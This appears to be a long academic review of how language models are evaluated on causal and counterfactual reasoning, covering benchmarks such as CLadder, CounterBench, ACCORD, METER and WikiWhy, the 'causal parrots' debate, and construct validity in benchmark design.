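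Clarke and colleagues therefore tried CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the 50% expected from guessing, and written reasoning did not help. The random forest trained only on CLadder scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues read this as a failure to generalize. But it is strange that GPT-5.6 Sol gets 93% on CLadder and scores at chance on a similar set, while a random forest with no understanding of the questions does well on both. The request for a one-word answer or the benchmark's stored answers may be part of the reason. Checking a few dozen items by hand would help to decide.

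Clarke and colleagues suggest three ways to keep using generated questions. Designers could make the generating program so faithful to the real world that its only patterns are real ones, though Clarke and colleagues think this is unlikely to succeed. Designers could also keep the program and all its output private, so that no model can train on them. Failing that, testers should always report the score of a simple program trained on the public questions, and treat only a model's score above that as a sign of reasoning. On CLadder, GPT-5.5 scores eight points above such a program.

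## Stories that contradict what the model already knows

Fictitious counterparts change the names in a text without contradicting anything people believe about the world. In a harsher test, the text states a causal relation that contradicts ordinary belief, and the model must answer from the text. The answer based on the text then differs from the answer based on general knowledge, so a tester can see which one the model gave.

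Here is an invented story of this kind. Heavy rain fell on the valley all week and emptied the reservoir, so the town banned garden hoses.

In the story, the rain causes the ban in two steps. We would normally expect rain to make a ban less likely, since rain fills reservoirs and towns ban hoses during droughts. If someone asks why the town banned hoses, the answer in the story traces back to the rain, but a reader who only skimmed it would probably blame a drought. The story is odd but possible (the rain might have burst a dam), and the reader doesn't need to know how the rain had this effect.

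### Changing the rules of a familiar task

An early general statement of the idea came from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They describe a task as a function

f_w : X → Y

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers, and w the conditions that hold while one answers. Most text assumes the same default conditions, such as counting in base 10. If a tester keeps the task f and changes w, a model that has learned the task itself should do about as well as before, while a model that has learned only the usual answers should do worse.

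Wu and colleagues built 11 such tasks. In the logic task, they rewrote true premises as false ones. For example, the premises that all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants imply that all corgis are plants. They told the model to assume no other knowledge of the world. They also asked it separately which statement was definitely true under the premises, that corgis are reptiles or that they are mammals. This check helps distinguish a model that overlooked the new premises from one that could not reason with them.

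The early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 mostly beat random guessing on the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. Some of the original logic problems already had false or uncertain premises. On these original problems, Wu and colleagues found that the models were right more often when more of the premises were true, and when the correct verdict matched their own assessment of whether the conclusion was true. These models are more than three years old, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

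### How Yamin and colleagues made their stories

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, tested causal stories directly. Each story starts from a chain of events in which each one causes the next:

V₁ → V₂ → … → Vₙ

The model sees only the story and must say whether one event causes another, either directly or through the events in between. There are three kinds of story:

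- For the synthetic stories, a language model invented the events and wrote one sentence for each link. There were about 2,500 of these, with 4 to 20 events each.
- For the semi-synthetic stories, the chains came from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from Wikipedia and other web pages, and GPT-4o wrote the sentences. These chains had 3 to 9 events.
- For the real-world stories, both the chains and the sentences came from CauseNet. A language model only checked that neighbouring sentences followed on from each other.

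Three graduate students from outside the research team reconstructed the chains in 150 stories of each kind, with two students reading each story. Both got the chain exactly right for 97% to 98% of the stories, so the text does contain the answer. However, the students had a list of the events and only had to put them in order, which is easier than deciding whether two events are linked.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering. They ran the CauseNet tests only on GPT-4o and the smaller Llama.

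### Taking the first event for the cause

A story can present its chain of events forwards or backwards. The hose story told backwards would begin with the ban, give the empty reservoir as its cause, and end with the rain. One synthetic story opens with a charity fundraiser, then describes the wine tasting that made it possible, and then the art exhibition that led to the wine tasting. Neither story conflicts with general knowledge, and both state which event caused which.

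GPT-4o did very well on forward stories but much worse on backward ones, where its scores fell further as the chains got longer. It often assumed that the event mentioned first was the cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both Llama models had the same weakness. Asking the models to reason step by step or showing them solved examples made little difference.

GPT-5 Thinking did about equally well in both directions. This suggests that it was reasoning and not following a shortcut, because a model that relies on the order of events should do badly on backward stories. The order problem may therefore have largely disappeared from current reasoning models. Yamin and colleagues also see a sign of reasoning in the few mistakes it made on forward stories, where several of the other models were almost perfect, but mistakes alone can't show that, since a model that was worse at reading would make them too.

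### Following belief against the text

To test the pull of general knowledge, Yamin and colleagues needed chains that imply unlikely links. For the synthetic stories, they had a language model produce pairs in which the second event is the reverse of what one would expect from the first, such as a stressful job and increased happiness, or lack of sleep and improved cognitive function. They put the first event of each pair in the first half of a chain and the second events in the other half:

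stressful job → lack of sleep → increased happiness → improved cognitive function

In the resulting story, the stressful job causes lost sleep, which leads to happiness. The correct answer is yes, but a model relying on general knowledge would answer no.

For the CauseNet stories, they asked the model, without showing it the story, whether one event typically affects another and whether such an effect would be atypical. About 5% of the links contradicted its answers. One chain, for example, led from streambank erosion to higher prices. They then compared 100 stories containing such links with 100 without them, all told forwards so that the order of events could not mislead the model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

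| Model and type of story | Belief and text | Question alone | Reasoning step by step | Chain written out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, semi-synthetic | Agree | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o, semi-synthetic | Conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o, real-world | Agree | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| GPT-4o, real-world | Conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, semi-synthetic | Agree | 88.4 | 83.7 | 99.5 |
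| Llama 3.1 8B, semi-synthetic | Conflict | 61.4 | 57.9 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real-world | Agree | 81.6 | 79.2 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real-world | Conflict | 48.8 | 49.9 | 93.2 |

A conflict arises only when a story implies a causal link that contradicts the model's prior knowledge, so a wrong answer to a conflicting question means denying that link. On semi-synthetic stories, GPT-4o answered 32.8% of the conflicting questions wrongly, compared with 0.2% when the story agreed with its prior knowledge. On real-world stories, its error rate rose from 9.1% to 47.9%. If the groups differed in no other way, the conflict caused wrong answers to about a third of the conflicting questions on semi-synthetic stories and nearly two-fifths on real-world stories.

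The real-world figure is less reliable because sentences from unrelated web pages do not always form a story. One real-world chain goes from bankruptcy to bad credit to rejection to anger. In the text, lenders reject people with bad credit, and a serial bully's anger comes from rejection. These are different kinds of rejection, so a careful reader could deny that bankruptcy leads to anger in this story. The semi-synthetic stories give a cleaner comparison because GPT-4o wrote each sentence to follow on from the last.

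On the synthetic stories, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse than the Llama models when a story contradicted the models' beliefs. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the larger models have stronger beliefs because they trained on more data. On CauseNet, though, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the small Llama on conflicting links. GPT-5 Thinking did much better than the others on the synthetic stories that contained conflicts.

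### Writing out the chain first

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on conflicting links by about six points and did little or nothing for Llama's. Yamin and colleagues got far better results by asking the model to write out the whole chain of events and using a program to extract the answer from it. This raised GPT-4o's scores on conflicting links by 31.5 points for semi-synthetic stories and 41.1 for real-world ones. This approach also did about 50% better than the other methods on the backward synthetic stories.

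The gain on backward stories disappeared when the model was given both the story and its own chain and had to answer the question itself. Yamin and colleagues conjecture that writing out the chain makes a model work through the whole text, but that the model returns to the shortcut when it is given the story again.

The gains on conflicting links are less impressive than they look. The prompt listed the events and required a single chain containing all of them, so the model could put events in the wrong order but could not leave any out as unrelated. And because these stories were told forwards, a program that listed the events in order of appearance would have scored close to 100% without understanding anything. The result for backward stories is much stronger evidence, because the same program would get every pair the wrong way round. A fairer test of conflicting links would add unrelated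 events to the list and let the model leave them out.

### Longer chains of odd premises

The CauseNet stories had at most nine events, and the number of steps between the two events in a question varied. *ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues, 2025) controlled the number of steps exactly. It distinguishes hypothetical situations that are plausible, such as a bird hitting a bridge instead of flying over it, from anti-factual ones that are implausible in the ordinary world, such as vegetarian cats. A model may know from its training what would happen in the first kind, but memory should help much less with the second.

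ACCORD adds anti-factual premises to questions from CommonsenseQA. One question asks where someone leaving the planet first ends up, and the usual answer is outer space. The premises say that paying debts is part of a forest, which is near the planet, and that outer space is part of a watch, which is not. They rule out the other options in the same way, so the answer that follows is "pay debts". A matching version keeps these premises but moves the word "not" so that they support outer space. Any difference between a model's scores on the two versions measures how much it benefits when the premises lead to the familiar answer.

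The model has to supply the rule that connects the premises, which in this case is

part_of(x, y) ∧ near(y, z) ⇒ near(x, z)

Six kinds of relation, including cause and effect, combine under rules such as "if x is part of y and y is near z, then x is near z." In a four-step item about what happens if someone kisses too long, the premises are that kissing causes paid work, paid work causes better understanding, better understanding causes dry pet food, and shortness of breath is a type of dry pet food, so the answer is shortness of breath.

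Roewer-Després and colleagues turned 74 questions into 2,864 test items, most with chains of one to five steps. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and seven other models, mostly smaller or older. Accuracy fell quickly as the chains got longer and was lower when the premises supported an unfamiliar answer. On those items it soon dropped below 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options. Adding irrelevant premises without changing the number of steps lowered accuracy only slightly.

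The models had to reply with the answer alone, and Roewer-Després and colleagues limited GPT-4o to 20 tokens. An item could contain 25 shuffled premises, which almost anyone would want to work through on paper. Having no room to do so could explain why scores fell towards 20%, but not why they fell below it. To score below 20%, the models must have favoured wrong options, most likely the familiar answer.

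Some of the rules are also doubtful. ACCORD treats nearness as if it carries along a chain, but a house can be near a shop and the shop near a station without the house being near the station. The intended answer is still the best supported of the five, though a strict reader might say that none of the answers follows. The study did not test people, and the researchers expect people would do poorly with limited time.

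### Three kinds of question about one text

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on more natural text. It has 4,145 short passages, each with three multiple-choice questions based on Pearl's three levels. The first asks for a cause or effect that the passage states, though Pearl's first level requires only association. The second asks what a new action would lead to, and the third is a counterfactual question.

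The passages came from four earlier collections, including WikiWhy. Li and colleagues gave each cause and effect to three strong models without the passage, and kept the pair only if all three answered that there was no inherent causal link. Every passage therefore states a link that the models would not predict from the cause and effect alone. The conflict is milder than in the hose story, where general knowledge suggests the opposite of what the text states.

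The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models saw no solved examples. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Who answered | Stated cause or effect | New action | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 90.4 | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.2 | 78.2 | 62.1 |
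| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.5 | 31.3 | 25.9 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

GPT-5 was less than three points behind people on stated causes and effects but almost 19 points behind on counterfactual questions. Giving Gemini 3 Pro solved examples raised its counterfactual score to 77.5%, still more than 13 points below people. The human scores come from five students who answered a sample of 100 items, so they could be off by several points, but not by enough to close the counterfactual gaps.

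The types of mistakes also changed from level to level. On questions about a stated cause or effect, 46% of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Gemini model, were true facts from the passage that had no causal bearing on the question. On counterfactual questions, 51% of its wrong answers had no support in the passage, and another 26% contradicted the passage or the question. Li and colleagues conclude that models become less faithful to the text as the questions get harder. In a small follow-up experiment, pointing out the relevant part of the passage raised scores by 3, 2.5 and 4.6 points on the three levels.

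That conclusion is plausible, but METER can't show how much of the decline comes from conflict with general knowledge. Counterfactual questions may be harder whatever the passage says. Li and colleagues could test this by asking the same three questions about the pairs their filter removed because models already linked them. If scores fell just as steeply on those pairs, the conflict would not be the reason.

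### When doubting the text is sensible

A model that trusts well-supported knowledge over one odd sentence may be behaving sensibly. Suppose that a claim like "the rain emptied the reservoir" is true once in a thousand cases. Suppose also that a writer would state it 90% of the time if it were true, and 1% of the time by mistake if it were false. The probability that it is true, given that the writer has stated it, is then

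(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

Readers who conclude that "emptied" is probably a slip for "filled" will usually be right. An assistant that believed every strange causal claim it read would be easy to mislead.

The calculation addresses whether rain really emptied the reservoir, but the tests mostly ask what follows from the text. Their instructions make this clear, so a model that answers from general knowledge has not answered the question it was asked. Wu and colleagues' logic task includes such an instruction, and ACCORD's prompt warns that the statements may disagree with the model's prior knowledge and adds "That is ok." Roewer-Després and colleagues included the warning because models had tended to refuse such questions, sometimes replying that the statements were incorrect. For the CauseNet stories, Yamin and colleagues asked what was true "according to the hypothetical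 narrative".

The reply is weaker for Yamin and colleagues' synthetic stories. Their prompt only told the model to use the story as context and then asked whether one event caused the other. A model could reasonably take this as a question about the world, so some of its "errors" on the stressful-job story may not be mistakes. The CauseNet results are therefore safer evidence, and GPT-4o still denied about a third of the conflicting links in the semi-synthetic stories. The objection also doesn't explain the errors on backward stories, because general knowledge gives no reason to think that the event mentioned first is the cause.

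People also reason less accurately when the premises contradict what they know, especially under time pressure, according to research cited by Roewer-Després and colleagues. Wu and colleagues expect that people could handle unfamiliar conditions given enough time. METER comes closest to testing this, since its students had to answer strictly from the passage and still got 91% of the counterfactual questions right.

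## What a correct "why" answer shows about causal reasoning

Researchers who build why benchmarks usually hope that a good score will show that a model can reason about causes. They seldom spell out the argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can answer a why question by retrieving one fact.
2. An acceptable answer must use a causal relation.
3. So acceptable answers are evidence of causal reasoning.

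Both premises are too strong. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that a model using a causal relation has worked with it and not merely repeated it.

### Can one retrieved fact be enough?

Someone may already have written down the causal link that a "why" question asks about, so a model could answer by recalling it. In WikiWhy, a keyword search ranked the passage stating the cause first 81% of the time. The model may not need an exact match. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who leaves their umbrella at home on a sunny morning and is caught in the rain that afternoon. Training data contains so many stories about weather and umbrellas that a model can say what happens next by recalling a similar one.

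A why question is more likely to require several facts if nobody has written about it. To explain why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah, for example, a model has to connect the facts with a rule about voting. Whether a why question needs more than one fact therefore depends on how the designers chose it.

### Must the answer use a causal relation?

An's citizenship rules out her voting, but it is not a cause in the "but for" sense, because she still could not have voted if she had been South Korean. Replacing "causal" with "explanatory" would fix the premise, but a good score would then be evidence of explanatory reasoning, which includes comparing dates and applying rules about citizenship.

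Benchmarks also accept answers that omit the causal relation. In one e-CARE item, Mary sends her boyfriend a crying emoticon and he immediately calls to comfort her. e-CARE's explanation is that emoticons are combinations of characters that represent emotions. Yang and colleagues call this incorrect. It is true and relevant, but it doesn't mention that people comfort someone they care about, which is why he called.

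Even a good short answer such as "he was hungry" doesn't state a causal relation, because "why" in the question already supplies it. A model could produce the answer just by associating pizza with hunger. But pizza is also associated with ovens, and "because of the oven" would be wrong. To do well on many questions, a model must at least distinguish causes and motives from other things associated with an event.

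### The "causal parrots" argument

The best-known objection to the conclusion comes from *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023). The title adapts "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 phrase for models that string words together by probability. *Causal Parrots* starts from the theorem that observations alone cannot, in general, determine what would happen if someone intervened. This makes it puzzling that language models answer any causal questions correctly.

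One explanation for a correct answer is that the training text already contains the results of other people's causal work. One person could measure altitude and temperature in many places and work out that higher places are colder because they are higher, and another could read the same thing on Wikipedia.

Zečević and colleagues make this precise with structural causal models, which give each variable an equation that fixes its value from its causes and from chance. Their example is that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head (a correlation of 0.79), presumably because wealth raises both. In a simplified version, let X mean that a country eats a lot of chocolate, Y that it has many laureates, and Z that it is rich. A and B are other conditions, and Z, A and B are each true half the time, independently of one another:

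X = Z ∧ A  and  Y = Z ∧ B

It follows that

P(Y) = 1/4, P(Y | X) = 1/2 and P(Y | do(X)) = 1/4

where do(X) means that someone makes the country eat more chocolate. A country that happens to eat a lot of chocolate is twice as likely as the average country to have many laureates, but making a country eat more has no effect. The figures for chocolate and prizes alone cannot show this. A reader who also has the sentence "wealth affects both, and chocolate does not affect prizes" can give the right answer without any experiment.

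Zečević and colleagues call a source of such statements a meta model, because what one observes in it answers questions about interventions in another system. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the causal fact was in its training data and giving it minimizes the training error. Proving this would take three steps:

- identifying the meta model that produced the causal statements in the training text
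- showing that those statements are the answers that best fit the training objective
- showing that language models do give them as answers

They consider the first two steps practically infeasible and tested only the third.

Zečević and colleagues first tested GPT-3, Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha) and Meta's OPT, and later added GPT-4. On 36 questions about everyday physics, the three older models scored 61%, 11% and 19%, and GPT-4 scored 92%. On 20 questions about chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, the older models scored 45%, 50% and 20%, and GPT-4 got every question right. GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training, though, because an earlier version was already online. The models also had to reconstruct six known causal graphs by answering questions about each pair of variables. The results were noisy, and GPT-3's graphs changed markedly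 when the researchers reworded the questions. The researchers conclude that the models are rather weak parrots.

Their experiments cannot distinguish a model that recites causal facts from one that reasons about causes, because both would answer correctly. One result counts against a strict reading of the conjecture. Some of the chains linked invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and GPT-4 answered all six of these questions correctly. No training text covers whether a Quab leads to a Wahrg. GPT-4 had probably learned the general pattern of such chains from text, but applying that pattern to things it has never read about is more than reciting. The conjecture is therefore plausible for links that many texts state, such as the one between altitude and temperature, and much less plausible for links that a model has to derive.

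Zečević and colleagues also distinguish knowing a causal fact from understanding it, and they tie understanding to learning from measurements. That is a very strict standard, since most people have never compared temperatures at different altitudes and know only from others that the air gets colder higher up. Zečević and colleagues remark that the models resemble people in this respect.

The dispute has continued with newer models. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that models can often imitate human causal reasoning using statistical patterns in text, but are not truly capable of abduction. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) argues that models infer general causal relationships from text, and that these match relationships in the world if the training text is well chosen. Under either view, we would expect models to answer many why questions correctly,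 so we cannot tell which view is right from benchmark scores alone.

### Causal knowledge as a useful thing in itself

Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness and colleagues were much more positive about the same generation of models in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). They reported that GPT-4 scored 97% on judging which of two things causes the other and 92% on counterfactual questions, according to *Causality for Large Language Models* by Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024).

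GPT-4's 97% score comes from the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a set of 108 pairs such as altitude and temperature. Researchers built the set for programs that work out the direction of cause from measurements, but GPT-4 saw only the names of the variables. Zečević and colleagues object that the set's makers do not guarantee that every answer is correct, and that some pairs are odd, such as the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. That pair is easy, though, because the protein content of milk cannot affect the date. Memorization is a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues point out that Kıcıman and colleagues' own checks showed that GPT-4 had memorized all or much of the data set, so its score on unpublished pairs might have been lower.

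The 92% comes from CRASS, a set of multiple-choice questions about altered situations that Yu and Zhou later used in Caliper. A model can answer many of these questions from general knowledge of how the world works.

Kıcıman and colleagues think this sort of knowledge is valuable even if a model has only learned it from text. A researcher estimating a drug's effect must first decide what might affect both who takes it and who recovers. Data alone usually cannot settle that, so the researcher relies on experts. Kıcıman and colleagues propose that language models could supply some of this knowledge, alongside the usual statistical methods.

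In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga, 2024), people who filled in a questionnaire judged GPT-4's causal graphs the most accurate, just ahead of graphs by human experts and far ahead of graphs that programs had learned from data. Combining GPT-4 with those programs produced graphs closer to the experts' than the programs produced alone. But people may prefer a graph because it matches common sense, which is not always right.

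The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zečević and colleagues say that their results do not contradict those of Kıcıman and colleagues, and that models could give causal research a "head start". Both positions are compatible with treating a correct answer to a "why" question as evidence that a model has useful causal knowledge, without taking a position on whether the model reasoned. The scores in this exchange are for GPT-4 and older models, so they are weak evidence of how well current models do.

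### Four criteria for a causal benchmark

Yang and colleagues reviewed 39 data sets and tasks used to test causal reasoning in language models and found that many could probably be solved by retrieving knowledge. They propose four properties that are desirable in a benchmark, though not all necessary. It should ask about interventions or counterfactuals, let the model answer freely instead of choosing from a list, let testers add factors gradually while keeping the same causal structure, and have answers that can't be retrieved from training text.

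The table shows how three sets of why questions measure up.

| Criterion | TellMeWhy | WikiWhy | CommonWhy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions or counterfactuals | Implied at most | Implied at most | Implied at most |
| Open-ended answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjustable difficulty | No | No | Possible, but not tested |
| Answers not retrievable | Often retrievable | Often retrievable | Mostly met |

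Why questions do best on openness. This removes the wording cues that helped models on COPA, at the price of harder marking.

A correct "why" answer is weaker evidence of counterfactual reasoning. Pearl places "why?" on the counterfactual level, but a model can name a cause without being able to say what would have happened without it. Testers could easily check for this, for example by also asking whether Cam would have ordered a pizza if he had just eaten. If a model says he ordered it because he was hungry, but that he would probably have ordered it anyway, its two answers are hard to reconcile.

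Most of these datasets offer no way to adjust difficulty. Nearly two-thirds of WikiWhy's explanations have a single step, and TellMeWhy's stories all have five sentences. CommonWhy's rules could take more conditions, so a tester could compare questions that need two facts with questions that need five. A gradual decline in accuracy as facts are added would be compatible with reasoning, since people also make more mistakes on longer problems and nobody concludes that they weren't reasoning about the short ones. A sudden collapse after one extra step would be more suspicious. Yang and colleagues therefore ask too much when they suggest that, within limits, adding one more variable should make no difference to a machine that has really learned how to work out causal relations.

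Yang and colleagues' main criterion is that a test should prevent retrieval from memory, and they list TellMeWhy and WinoWhy among the datasets that allow it. They recommend fictional or uninformative settings. They also accept that causal reasoning requires commonsense knowledge, which comes from memory, but that this knowledge is not enough by itself. For why questions, the criterion should therefore apply only to the answer, not to the commonsense knowledge needed to reach it. Invented names, as in MemoReason, suit this better than the symbols in Caliper.

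### People answer from memory too

Most people asked why the pavement is wet say that it has rained, without working anything out. Yang and colleagues argue that it is still fair to demand more of a model, because people could answer a similar question about a fictional setting equally well, purely by reasoning.

Yang and colleagues give no evidence for "equally well". They also doubt that people could work out causal relations from statements about which variables are independent when letters stand in for the variables, which is a reason to question the claim. People do better when they know what the variables are, as models often do. A drop in a model's score after the names are changed therefore shows little until people have taken the same test. The students' high scores on METER support Yang and colleagues' general point, but not the word "equally".

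People may also answer "why" questions from memory, but that does not make these questions good tests of causal reasoning. A person's answer that the pavement is wet because it rained is weak evidence too. We believe that people can reason about causes because they can also answer follow-up questions, for example by saying that the pavement under an awning will be dry or that a burst pipe would have the same effect. Asking models such questions would hold them to the same standard.

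### Formal counterfactual questions

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, AAAI 2026) takes the opposite approach and removes everyday knowledge. It has 1,200 yes/no questions about chains of five to nine events with made-up names such as "Ziklo", and half the answers are "yes". In one template, X causes V₁, V₁ causes V₂, V₁ and V₂ together cause V₃, V₃ causes V₄, V₄ and X together cause V₅, and V₅ causes Y. The question is whether Y would occur if neither X nor V₃ did.

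Without V₃ there is no V₄. V₅ needs both V₄ and X, so it does not occur, and neither does Y, so the answer is no. To reach this answer, the reader must assume that each event happens only through its listed causes. The word "causes" does not imply this in ordinary English, since smoking causes lung cancer but some people who have never smoked get it.

Other questions change one event, add a second change that depends on the first, or include something the reader has observed. In the last type, a common cause affects both the changed event and the outcome.

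The models all date from 2024 or earlier. Each was tested with a plain prompt, with CausalCoT, a prompt for a formal causal analysis, and with Chen and colleagues' own method, CoIn. The CoIn instructions are to extract the causal links, infer the background conditions from what happened, apply the imagined change, work forwards to the outcome, and check every step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

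| Model | Plain prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |

Guessing on 1,200 questions would usually score between about 47% and 53%, so most models performed at chance with the plain prompt. On four of the five question types, GPT-4o mini gave the same reply to every question.

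Chen and colleagues report that CausalCoT improved most models little or not at all, but raised the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 by more than 22 points. In 86% of the mistakes they analyzed under CausalCoT, the model identified the causal links correctly but drew the wrong inference from them.

Most of the stronger models could do the task when told how, so the low scores with the plain prompt do not show that these models were incapable of it. But CoIn supplies the whole procedure, so a high score with it shows that a model can carry out a causal analysis, not that it would think of one. Zečević and colleagues similarly argue that worked examples make it hard to tell whether a model understands the task or is copying the demonstrated steps.

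Clarke and colleagues report the puzzling result that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored at chance on CounterBench. Four models from 2024 reached about 90% with CoIn, so it is unlikely that many of the stored answers are wrong. A problem with the prompt or with how the test handled the replies seems at least as likely as a real inability, and running CoIn on the newer models would be a quick way to check.

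### One ability or two?

Everyday why questions and formal counterfactual questions are difficult in different ways. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides counterfactual reasoning into four stages: identifying the variables, working out what affects what, recognizing the imagined change, and inferring its result. Its example is a student from a low-income family who has no tutor, studies five hours a week and scores 78. To work out how the student would have scored with a tutor, one keeps the family income fixed, estimates the new study time (nine hours), and uses it to estimate the new score (85).

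CounterBench states the variables, the links and the imagined change, so the model does nearly all its work in the last stage. An everyday why question mostly tests the first two stages, because the model must think of a suitable cause among everything it knows and seldom has to calculate anything. A person could easily be good at one kind of question and bad at the other. For example, an experienced mechanic may know at once why an engine stalls but struggle with a puzzle about Ziklos.

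The first two stages also have their own difficulties. On CRASS, GPT-4o was good at identifying what changes (an F1 score of 92.5 out of 100) but worse at finding the steps between that change and the outcome (78.5). Those steps are the mechanism, which WikiWhy tests and CounterBench provides.

Wang and colleagues' WhatIfBench falls between the two kinds of test. Its questions are counterfactual, but models must supply the variables and mechanisms themselves. All six models had higher process scores on science and technology questions than on history and society questions. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 72.77% on the first group and 57.38% on the second. Formal skill at tracing consequences should not vary this much by topic, so the gap suggests that subject knowledge matters a lot, or that causal links about society are harder to state clearly.

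Nobody has shown whether the two kinds of test measure the same ability. The CommonWhy and CounterBench papers test different models, so their scores cannot be compared. Even if they tested the same models, CounterBench with a plain prompt would help little, because nearly every model scores 50% on it and the scores therefore cannot rank them.

Scores can also depend on how willing a model is to commit to an answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) had models label counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional. GPT-5.2 caught only 20% of the invalid claims, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo caught 75%, probably because GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92% of the time. It may have reasoned badly, but it may also just have been more reluctant to commit.

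### When a score deserves the name

Psychologists have long asked whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, a property they call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined this question for language models, with 29 reviewers assessing 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but only 53% gave evidence that their benchmark measured it. Only 32% compared models with people, and 16% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty.

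Several of Bean and colleagues' recommendations apply to why questions. A benchmark should define what it tests, and it can do this partly by stating what does not count, for example that repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning. A why benchmark would also have to state whether motives and grounds count as causes. When a benchmark requires world knowledge but does not aim to measure it, they recommend testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. They mention commonsense reasoning as a case where knowledge is hard to separate from the ability being tested. CommonWhy could follow this advice by first asking when An was born and when Choi took office, then counting only the why questions whose facts the model knew. They also recommend checking for contamination, keeping some questions private, and studying whether errors come from the ability being tested or from something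 else.

A further test is whether scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together as they should. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a latent factor model for this, which in its simplest form is

sᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j, θᵢ is the model's level of the underlying ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and εᵢⱼ is the error, which covers everything else. If scores and ability are in standard units and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their λ values, so benchmarks with values of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

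If a "why" benchmark measures causal reasoning, its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other causal tests than with scores on tests of something else. A high correlation with causal tests is not enough on its own, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so nearly all benchmarks will correlate to some extent. SimpleQA, which tests recall of short facts, would be a good comparison. If CommonWhy scores correlated more strongly with SimpleQA than with a working version of CounterBench, the simplest explanation would be that CommonWhy mainly measures how many facts a model knows.

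Whether correlations would be enough depends on how validity is defined. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts three philosophical accounts. On the oldest, from 1955, a test is valid if its scores relate to other measurements as a theory of the ability predicts. On Samuel Messick's account, the interpretation people put on a score needs support. On Denny Borsboom's, the ability must exist and must produce the scores. Zečević and colleagues' objection matters most under Borsboom's standard, since a model could pass a why test by reciting causal statements, without any causal reasoning. Messick's standard is easier to meet because a benchmark's makers can claim less. The claim that a model can usually give an acceptable reason for an everyday event needs much less support than the claim that it reasons about causes.
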